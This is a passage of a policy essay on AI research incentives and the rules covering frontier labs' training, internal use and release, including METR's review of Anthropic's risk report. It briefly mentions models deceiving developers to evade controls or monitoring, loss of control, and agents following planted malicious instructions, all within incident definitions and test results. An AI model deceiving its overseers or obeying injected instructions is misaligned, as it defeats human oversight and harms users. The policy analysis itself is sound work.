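METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

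In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Readers would have understood the situation better if they had learned that the factor was about two, rather than only that it was less than two. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning.

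That threshold comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and how it plans to deal with them. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research. Rodriguez reports that by the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 had practical consequences.

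Anthropic addressed the threshold in documents it filed with US securities regulators before selling shares to the public. In early November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's report, it said that it had met it. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. When Rodriguez wrote about the filing, Anthropic had not announced a response and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

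In May, METR (2026) had also found that the previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly designed questions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish these criticisms, but such reviews depend on the company's consent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, had the authority to ask for an outside review of the August report but had not used it when that report came out, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

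### What the US government publishes

CAISI, the federal testing centre, could give the public information that companies do not control. It used to publish some of its results. In September 2025, for example, it released a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

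CAISI has since stopped publishing its findings. Federal officials can still examine a model when a developer offers it under the June 2026 order, so the government may know more than the public about some models. Without the test findings, voters and independent researchers cannot judge whether officials responded sensibly. Publishing the findings would reveal more about finished models than about the research behind them, since CAISI mostly tests models at or near release.

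Congress could get information about the research itself by subpoenaing Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested. Legislators could then read the evidence without Anthropic having to share it with competitors.

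## What decides which research the companies pursue?

AI companies mostly choose research that they expect to make money from or that helps them keep up with their rivals. Their managers' beliefs about where the technology is heading also influence the choice. Economists have studied similar choices in medicine, energy and manufacturing, and much of their reasoning applies to AI. That reasoning explains how a well-informed company that means no harm can still neglect the research that would help the public most.

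### Captured returns and spillovers

A company captures a return on its research when the research raises its sales or lowers its costs. Other benefits go to people who don't pay for them. DeepMind's competitors, for example, paid nothing for its scaling law. Research can also harm outsiders. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. Economists use the term "externalities" for benefits and harms to people other than those who decide on an activity.

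*Preparing for Launch*, an essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, lists AI research that markets may neglect for this reason. Its examples include AI that repeats published experiments to check them, the study of medical treatments that nobody can patent, and basic neuroscience with no immediate commercial use. The essay acknowledges that the leading companies have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models. But in the worst case that incentive would be tiny compared with the harm to the public, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage an engineered virus does.

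Fist and colleagues add that the order of discoveries can matter as much as the discoveries themselves. An AI system can use the same abilities to attack computer networks or repair them, and the damage may depend on which use people develop first. A company that sells to both attackers and defenders has only a weak reason to make sure the defenders are ready.

### An example with two lines of research

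Suppose a company has one unit of computing power and can use it for either of two lines of research. Line A improves the company's product but creates risks for others. Line B produces safety tests that anyone can use.

| | Company | Everyone else | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A: a more capable product | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Line B: safety tests anyone can use | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The company picks A, because 3 is more than 1. Society would have been better off with B, by 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

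The company would still choose line A if it had to pay for all the harm, because A would earn it 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, compared with 1 from B. Most of the problem in this example is that the company cannot charge other people for the value they get from the safety tests, so liability would need to be combined with a subsidy.

Companies do some safety testing but stop too early. The first tests may be worth a great deal to a company, because customers avoid a product that fails in obvious ways, but later tests are worth less to it. Nobody knows how much more testing companies should do, because a company can estimate its own returns but has no record of the harms and benefits to everyone else.

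### Acemoglu's argument

Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, argues that markets make this kind of mistake systematically. He is a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, and his argument has four premises:

1. Different technologies can do similar jobs, and researchers are scarce. A scientist who works on petrol engines is not working on electric ones.
2. Researchers and companies go where the profit is. Profit tends to be higher in large markets and where sellers can charge a large markup, meaning a price well above cost.
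3. Profit differs from social value. It leaves out harm to outsiders, and a large markup may reflect weak competition or generous insurance instead of a better product.
4. Research builds on earlier research in the same field, so a field that is ahead becomes easier to advance. Economists call this path dependence.

It follows that too much research goes into technologies with high markups or harmful side effects, and that path dependence enlarges the error. Acemoglu derives a formula for its size. For two technologies with the same markup, of which only the second harms outsiders, it reduces to:

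best ratio ÷ market ratio = (1 − τ)^(σ/(1 − δσ))

Each ratio compares how far the second technology has advanced with how far the first has. τ is the harm as a share of what the second technology adds to output, σ measures how easily the economy can switch between the two technologies, and δ measures path dependence. The formula holds only if δσ is below 1. If δσ is above 1, path dependence is so strong that only one of the technologies keeps advancing.

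Acemoglu applies this to industrial automation, which he compares with technologies that make workers more productive. The harm is the pay that people lose when a machine replaces them and their next job pays less. He puts τ at 0.07, σ at 1.69 and δσ at 0.40. The exponent is then 1.69 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 2.8, and 0.93^2.8 ≈ 0.82. A harm of 7% therefore makes the best ratio of automation to the other technologies 18% lower than the market's.

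The loss to society is modest in this case, about 1% of consumption, and it falls to 0.2% if displaced workers lose half as much pay. Acemoglu found larger distortions in medicine, where treatments have higher markups than prevention, and in car engines. In both, the best ratio was roughly half the market's. If the calculation for engines includes climate damage to the whole world and not only to the United States, research on fossil-fuel engines should almost stop. Acemoglu calls all these estimates suggestive, and none of them covers AI research.

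He also describes three distortions that he does not try to measure: researchers may follow fashions, companies may crowd into the same approach, and market incentives don't reflect effects on inequality. Fashion may matter a good deal in AI, where many researchers regard matching human abilities as the most prestigious goal.

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply the argument to AI in the workplace. They think companies invest too little in tools that create new tasks for people. Automation weakens workers' bargaining power, so a manager may prefer it even if the firm produces less, as long as shareholders end up with more. Developers that already sell automation keep improving it, and start-ups build what those developers might buy.

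Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that a developer that expects machines to exceed all human abilities within a few years will see little point in tools for workers. In February 2026, they doubted that such machines were close. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which makes the developers' expectation harder to dismiss.

### Replies to Acemoglu

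In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans thinks that anyone who wants to redirect a technology must first identify what the market fails to price, such as the pollution from fossil fuels. He finds no equally clear failure in the case for pro-worker AI. He also thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. Under that definition, AI should expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. When schools taught everyone to read, literacy lost its premium, yet nobody thinks schooling was bad for workers.

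Gans also objects that people are bad at predicting the effects of technology. An AI teaching assistant might lead schools to hire more teachers, or it might let less skilled people do the same work. *The mirage of pro-worker AI via public policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with Gans and adds that private firms are better placed to spot opportunities because they see conditions first-hand.

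These objections seriously weaken the case for "pro-worker AI" as a category that officials could use. They apply less to Acemoglu's 2023 model, which includes an estimate of a specific harm to displaced workers. They also apply less to research with dangerous applications. If an AI model helps someone attack a power grid, the people who lose electricity suffer a harm for which the developer never agreed to compensate them. The market failure is easy to identify in that case, but the probability and size of the harm are hard to estimate.

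Governments might also choose worse than markets do. Acemoglu accepts this, so he concentrates on distortions that officials could measure without judging which technology is most promising. Carbon emissions meet that condition fairly well, but automated AI research does not yet, because there is no agreed estimate of the harm it might cause.

Powerful interests could also capture the policy. Acemoglu notes that corruption and politics spoiled much past industrial policy. An essay on AI governance in Just Security suggests that the largest AI companies ask for regulation partly because they hope it will raise their competitors' costs.

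### The race between companies

Competition can also push a company into research it would prefer to postpone. Suppose two companies are working on a risky line of research, such as full automation of their own AI development. If both go slowly, they have time to make their systems safe, and each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 2. If only one rushes, it wins most of the customers and gets 4, and the other gets 1. The table gives one company's results.

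| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | 3 | 1 |
| Company rushes | 4 | 2 |

Rushing raises the company's payoff by 1, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2, although each would get 3 if both went slowly. A company's leaders can therefore sincerely call for the whole industry to slow down while their own researchers continue at full speed. If they slowed down alone, they would lose their position and the rival would still rush.

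Suppose instead that rushing alone is worth only 2.5, because an accident would ruin the company that caused it. Each company now does best by going slowly if it expects its rival to go slowly, and by rushing if it expects its rival to rush. Reliable information about the rival's research could then be enough to slow both companies. With the original numbers, they would also need an enforceable rule or agreement. Which numbers are more realistic depends on how dangerous the companies' leaders think the research is, and they disagree about that.

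Fear of AI can speed up the race to build it. In *Whose Safety?*, a critical study of the AI safety field, Silva (2026) argues that belief in a catastrophic threat has motivated people in this movement to build advanced AI first. Someone who thinks a careless rival would cause a disaster has a reason to rush even without a profit motive.

The race affects the direction of research as well as its speed, because a company afraid of falling behind favours work that will produce results soon. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes corporate research teams moving closer to product teams and keeping more of their findings internal. Governments face a similar problem, because research may move abroad if one country regulates alone. The *Just Security* essay gives this as one reason why most states have hesitated to regulate.

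### How much research is about safety?

Safety's share of AI research has grown quickly from almost nothing, but it is still small. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences. AI safety made up 0.5% of the papers in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025, by which time it had overtaken AI ethics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports a similar rise at three of the largest machine-learning conferences, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

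Other figures differ because they count different things:

| Source | Papers counted | Share on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Silva | Ten leading AI conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three machine-learning conferences, 2026 | 8.3% |
| Fist and colleagues | AI papers in general, older data | About 2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies, 2020 to March 2025 | 16% |
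| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from six US universities, 2020 to March 2025 | 12% |

Silva defines safety as the alignment, interpretation and security of highly capable systems, and classes the reliability of narrower systems separately. Strauss and colleagues include reliability and bias, so their shares are higher. The classifiers in both conference counts use only titles and abstracts, so they would miss a paper that deals with safety only in its main text.

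These are shares of papers, not of money or computing power, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's estimate of about 6% for its own research computing. The growth is still evidence that researchers' priorities can change substantially without a law telling them what to study.

Research labelled "safety" covers only some of the harms AI can cause. Silva found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated measurements, which are better suited to testing whether a model will help someone make a weapon than how it treats job applicants.

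### What companies publish about safety

Companies devote a larger share of their papers to safety than universities do. Strauss and colleagues studied 9,439 generative AI papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities. This is strong evidence that companies do not leave such work to others.

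Most of this research concerns models before release, including testing and alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Far less of it concerns what happens once people use the product. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. In just over five years, the companies produced about eight papers on misinformation, while the universities produced 53. None of the papers examined addiction to AI systems or emotional relationships with them.

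The theory of captured returns predicts roughly this pattern. Alignment makes a model more useful to customers as well as safer, and it helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products successful. A study of how a chatbot harms its users brings in no revenue and may give evidence to people suing the company. Companies also hold the records of how people use their products, which may be one reason universities also publish so little about these harms.

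Strauss and colleagues' second explanation is that a philosophy concerned with human extinction has drawn attention away from present harms. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility would consider that a sensible priority. The evidence also has gaps, because the researchers found the high-risk papers by searching for keywords and left out system cards, where companies report many of their safety tests.

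### Is company research narrower?

Klinger and colleagues described a "narrowing of AI research" in 2020. According to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), they and others found that AI research was concentrating on a limited number of tasks and methods, especially where companies took part.

The field as a whole has since concentrated heavily on language models. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword, but in 2025, 3,720 out of 19,800 did, or 19%. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Machine translation, once a major subject at the main language conference, stopped growing. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) also suggests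 that deep learning, the family of methods behind all these models, overshadows other topics.

These counts combine companies and universities, so they cannot settle whether companies are narrower. Studies that separate the two give a mixed picture:

- *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that universities leaned towards basic methods and theory, and companies towards running large models efficiently and selling them.
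- *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers increasingly cited one another and preferred recent work. Its citation figures cover 2018 to 2022.
- Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, compared the methods, data and wording of language research from 2000 to 2022. Company and university papers became more alike, particularly after major technical changes.

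The growing similarity that Zhao and colleagues found could mean that companies' interests had broadened, or that universities had followed companies into the same topics. The second would be more worrying for anyone who relies on universities to explore what companies neglect. Yet *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that the two groups worked together less than one would expect on AI papers from 2021 to early 2025. It left open whether their topics are now moving apart.

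The evidence that AI research is concentrated across the field is therefore much stronger than the evidence that companies cause it. Universities may have turned to language models simply because the models work. Published papers also leave out much of what companies study.

### The case for letting companies choose

Customers show what they want by what they pay for, so a company that sells to millions of people learns things no official could find out by asking. Acemoglu himself assumes that markets are best placed to experiment with new methods. He cites research which found that traditional US Defense Department contracts had become less effective over time, while more open-ended ones produced more successful innovations.

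What people buy is an imperfect guide to what is good for them. In the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion a year on dietary supplements, though most supplements have little evidence behind them. Customers also have no reason to pay for the protection of strangers, so demand is the poorest guide to a product's effects on strangers, which are the effects that cause the problem.

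Competition also lets companies try different approaches at once. If one is wrong, another may be right, whereas a government that chose a single approach could waste years. This benefit depends on how much the approaches differ, and the rush into language models suggests that rivals often copy one another. But it also shows how fast a competitive field can move. Language model papers grew from under 4% of the total to 19% in three years, and a government programme with a fixed agenda would probably have taken longer to respond.

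Companies have also paid for basic science. Fist and colleagues give as examples AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of biological molecules, Google's work on new materials, and Microsoft's work on weather forecasting. Google has also spent ten years mapping brains, although Fist and colleagues expect markets to neglect basic neuroscience. Such projects can bring a company prestige, recruits and sometimes a product, so the company gets part of the return even when much of the benefit goes to others.

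The public cannot count on this research continuing, because a company can redirect it when its commercial position changes. Strauss and colleagues found signs that both companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, which had taken on developing Google's main commercial model, Gemini.

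## Which existing rules reach research inside companies?

Existing rules affect company research mainly by requiring reports about its dangers or by delaying the release of its results. No law in the United States dictates what a frontier developer studies or requires government approval for a training run. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so federal officials have relied on executive orders, export controls and informal requests. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

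### Choosing and testing ideas

Almost no AI rules apply while researchers choose ideas and test them. Ordinary laws on copyright, privacy and hacking still apply, but they don't concern what a company chooses to research.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)). It also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research (Article 2(6)). Kwon and Casper read this second exemption narrowly. They think it covers models built for safety research, such as one deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it, but not a model that helps a company develop its next commercial product.

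China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a company develops and keeps to itself. However, China's research ethics rules, in force since December 2023, do cover the choice of projects. A company working in an ethically sensitive field must have an ethics committee, which reviews projects before they start. Outside experts must then review the riskiest projects again, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems for decisions that affect safety or health. A company's own committee may be reluctant to block a project that its managers want. American companies face no comparable review requirement.

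### Training

The US government briefly required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any large training run (above 10^26 operations) that they were doing or planning. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Biden imposed these requirements in an October 2023 order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

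Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would take 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the training-run threshold of 10^26 operations.

The order gave officials time to prepare for what a training run might produce, but no power to stop the run. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, about a year after the reporting began, and no federal rule has replaced it.

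The three state laws apply once training begins, but none requires notice of a particular run. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that raised billions from investors but had few sales could therefore train a frontier model without having to report on how it uses the model internally.

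From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will also prohibit large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York will have a similar register. These are the closest any American law comes to a licence for frontier research, but the statement contains nothing about the research itself, and the state does not assess whether the research is safe.

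The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations gives it earlier notice. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, so the notice may come before training ends. The EU presumes that models that reach it pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a large scale. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, asks them to assess this risk throughout a model's life, including during development.

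### Internal use

SB 53 is the only American law in force that specifically covers internal use of frontier models. Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also explain how they review their safety measures before releasing a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally."

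Under California's SB 53, the company has to follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This makes formerly voluntary promises enforceable. But the company still writes the promises, and it can weaken them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Automated AI research is not on this list, so a company has to assess it only if it could lead to one of those outcomes. Doubling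 the speed of research would not by itself require a report.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publicly disclose risk assessments for internally used models, but late amendments removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Companies now send the state confidential summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. At OpenAI's estimated 2024 rate of spending, $1 million would pay for less than two hours of research computing. A fine that small probably matters less to a large developer than the publicity of a lawsuit.

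New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is close to SB 53 because the state rewrote it to match. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks that the two laws require as identical, though the wording differs slightly. The text published by the New York State Senate requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York may be stricter in practice, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The RAISE Act's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

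Illinois requires the same confidential summaries of internal risk and adds an annual independent audit. The audits and safety frameworks begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and payment may not depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the company may make them work on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report. If officials ask to see the report, the company can still redact trade secrets, so they may know less than the auditor.

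It is uncertain how far the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use," and under one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law), a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models that companies use in their own operations. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal purposes that are not essential to serving customers, but models with systemic risk remain subject to the Act's duties.

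Yet Kwon and Casper also conclude that, for models a company uses only internally, European regulators will mostly receive a high-level description of its safety procedures. The code requires a detailed report, with test results, only when a company places a model on the market. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company should owe the detailed report too. Regulators or courts will have to resolve the conflict.

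### Incident reports and whistleblowers

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents," including those that arise from internal use. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours.

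California and Illinois define these incidents narrowly. Their definition covers:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from one of the catastrophic risks
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

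Under this definition, a company would not have to report the theft of its best model if nobody was hurt. It also would not have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's computers, unless the agent had deceived its developer or caused enormous damage. The California amendments narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. This spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but the state may learn little from near misses as a result.

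Under a broader rule in the EU's code of practice, companies that sign the code must report serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure even if they never release the model.

Employees can warn officials about dangers that a company has not reported. California forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and update the employee monthly on the investigation. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

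This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who noticed something alarming while designing a training method might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. The late amendments removed protection for contractors. Illinois has nearly the same rules as California, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law.

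### Release

Federal policy focuses on the release of models and is officially voluntary. The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), offers developers a review of up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. Developers may ask for this decision while a model is in development. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models.

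Ten days after signing this order, the administration used a separate power, export controls, to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. Export controls treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers to ensure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.

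According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

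The order also reached research inside the company, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models even in their own work. Export controls can therefore affect internal deployment immediately, but they exclude people by nationality, regardless of how they use the model.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI began a preview for about 20 companies. It scheduled the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). OpenAI said it would have preferred a normal release. A White House official denied having approved the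 launch, saying no approval was necessary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But the government had just shut down a competitor's models, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice. Both interventions were short compared with the months that developers often keep finished models to themselves. OpenAI's staff could also have kept using GPT-5.6 during the preview, so the delay did not necessarily slow its research.

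In August, the government and leading companies agreed on a more detailed review process, which the government did not publish. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials want to review models as close to launch as possible. The process appears to exclude models with openly available weights. A company's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review. If officials enforce that condition, the review will affect companies' internal use of models as well as their release, but only for companies that volunteer and for up to 30 days.

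Other governments also focus on the release of models. Companies that sign the EU's code must give regulators a detailed safety report when they place a model with systemic risk on the market. China requires a security assessment and registration for public-facing services that could influence public opinion. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, so its access depends on developers' consent. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and in July 2026 it tested two advanced models with important cyber safeguards switched off.

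### The September 2026 accord

The broadest federal initiative, a two-page accord on "super intelligence" (the president's preferred term for AI), covers training as well as release but has no legal force. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Executives from Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

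Under the accord, each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses the monitoring and the internal checks, and a committee of independent directors receives the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the president called the agreement morally binding and wanted AI companies to police themselves. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could comply while checking very different things.

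On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for some of these commitments, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have its board committee review compliance. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the government cannot fine a company for missing them.

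### The rules at each stage

The table shows where each rule applies. "Voluntary" means that a company can decline without breaking the law.

| Rule | Status | Ideas and experiments | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Revoked in 2025 | None | Reports on planned runs, security and tests | None specific | None specific |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary | None | Company may ask if a model qualifies | Reported limits on staff access during review | Review of up to 30 days |
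| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Binding, since withdrawn | None | None | Barred foreign staff | Barred foreign users |
| US accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | None | Company monitoring and audit | Company monitoring and audit | Company monitoring and audit |
| California SB 53 | In force | None | Law applies once a large run starts | Safety framework and confidential summaries | Public report |
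| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | None | Registration | Safety framework and confidential summaries | Public report |
| Illinois law | From January 2027, partly 2028 | None | Registration | As in California, plus audits | Public report |
| EU AI Act and code | In force | Mostly exempt | Notice at 10^25 and risk assessment | Probably covered | Detailed report to regulators |
| UK testing | Voluntary | None | None | None | Tests of models |
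| China's rules | In force | Ethics review of sensitive projects | Ethics review of sensitive projects | Generative AI rules exempt it | Security assessment and registration |

No rule in the table requires a company to reveal how it divides its computing power among lines of research. A government that enforced every one of these rules would still learn much more about the dangers of particular models than about the direction of research.

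### Three gaps in the rules for internal use

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and one federal bill, and found three gaps.

California and New York both require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on its work. A model can go from an experiment to a tool that hundreds of researchers need every day without anyone formally deciding to deploy it. Companies can therefore disagree in good faith about when the duty begins, and one that wants to avoid the review can put it off.

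Reviews also happen at fixed points while internal systems keep changing. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do far more, although each change was too small to meet the company's own definition of a significant update. The EU's code comes closer to solving this by requiring a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, but the company decides whether a change is material.

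The third gap is that regulators often know too little to ask for more information. Even an agency that can demand documents must know that a model exists before asking about it, and outsiders cannot alert the agency to a model they have never used. The New York register will list the companies but not their internal models, and incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong.

Illinois passed its law several months after Kwon and Casper published their paper. Starting in 2028, the law narrows this last gap by letting an independent auditor compare a company's safety framework with what the company does. It leaves the other problems largely unsolved, since it repeats the undefined phrase about extensive internal use and lets companies decide when a modified model needs a new disclosure.

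Kwon and Casper suggest basing the rules on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work, instead of on whether the company calls the system research. But officials would still depend on the company to describe how it uses the system. A limit on the total computing power a model uses internally would be easier to check but might cover harmless work and miss dangerous work. An overly broad rule could also burden ordinary experiments.

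### Legal limits on the US government

Some of these gaps reflect political choices, but American law also limits what the government can require. A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies. This is why the 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act and the June directive relied on export controls. A new president can also quickly revoke rules made this way, as happened with the 2023 order.

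Export controls are unusually powerful because Congress exempted most decisions under them from ordinary court review. They affect company research more than university research because they generally exclude published information and fundamental research whose results scientists intend to share widely. A company that keeps its methods secret cannot use that exclusion.

#### Free speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are stricter when a law requires opinions on disputed subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation.

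A duty to report training compute would probably be easier to defend than a duty to publish an opinion on whether a company's research could cause a catastrophe. SB 53 falls between the two because it requires companies to state facts about their procedures and also to summarise their assessments of risks on which experts disagree.

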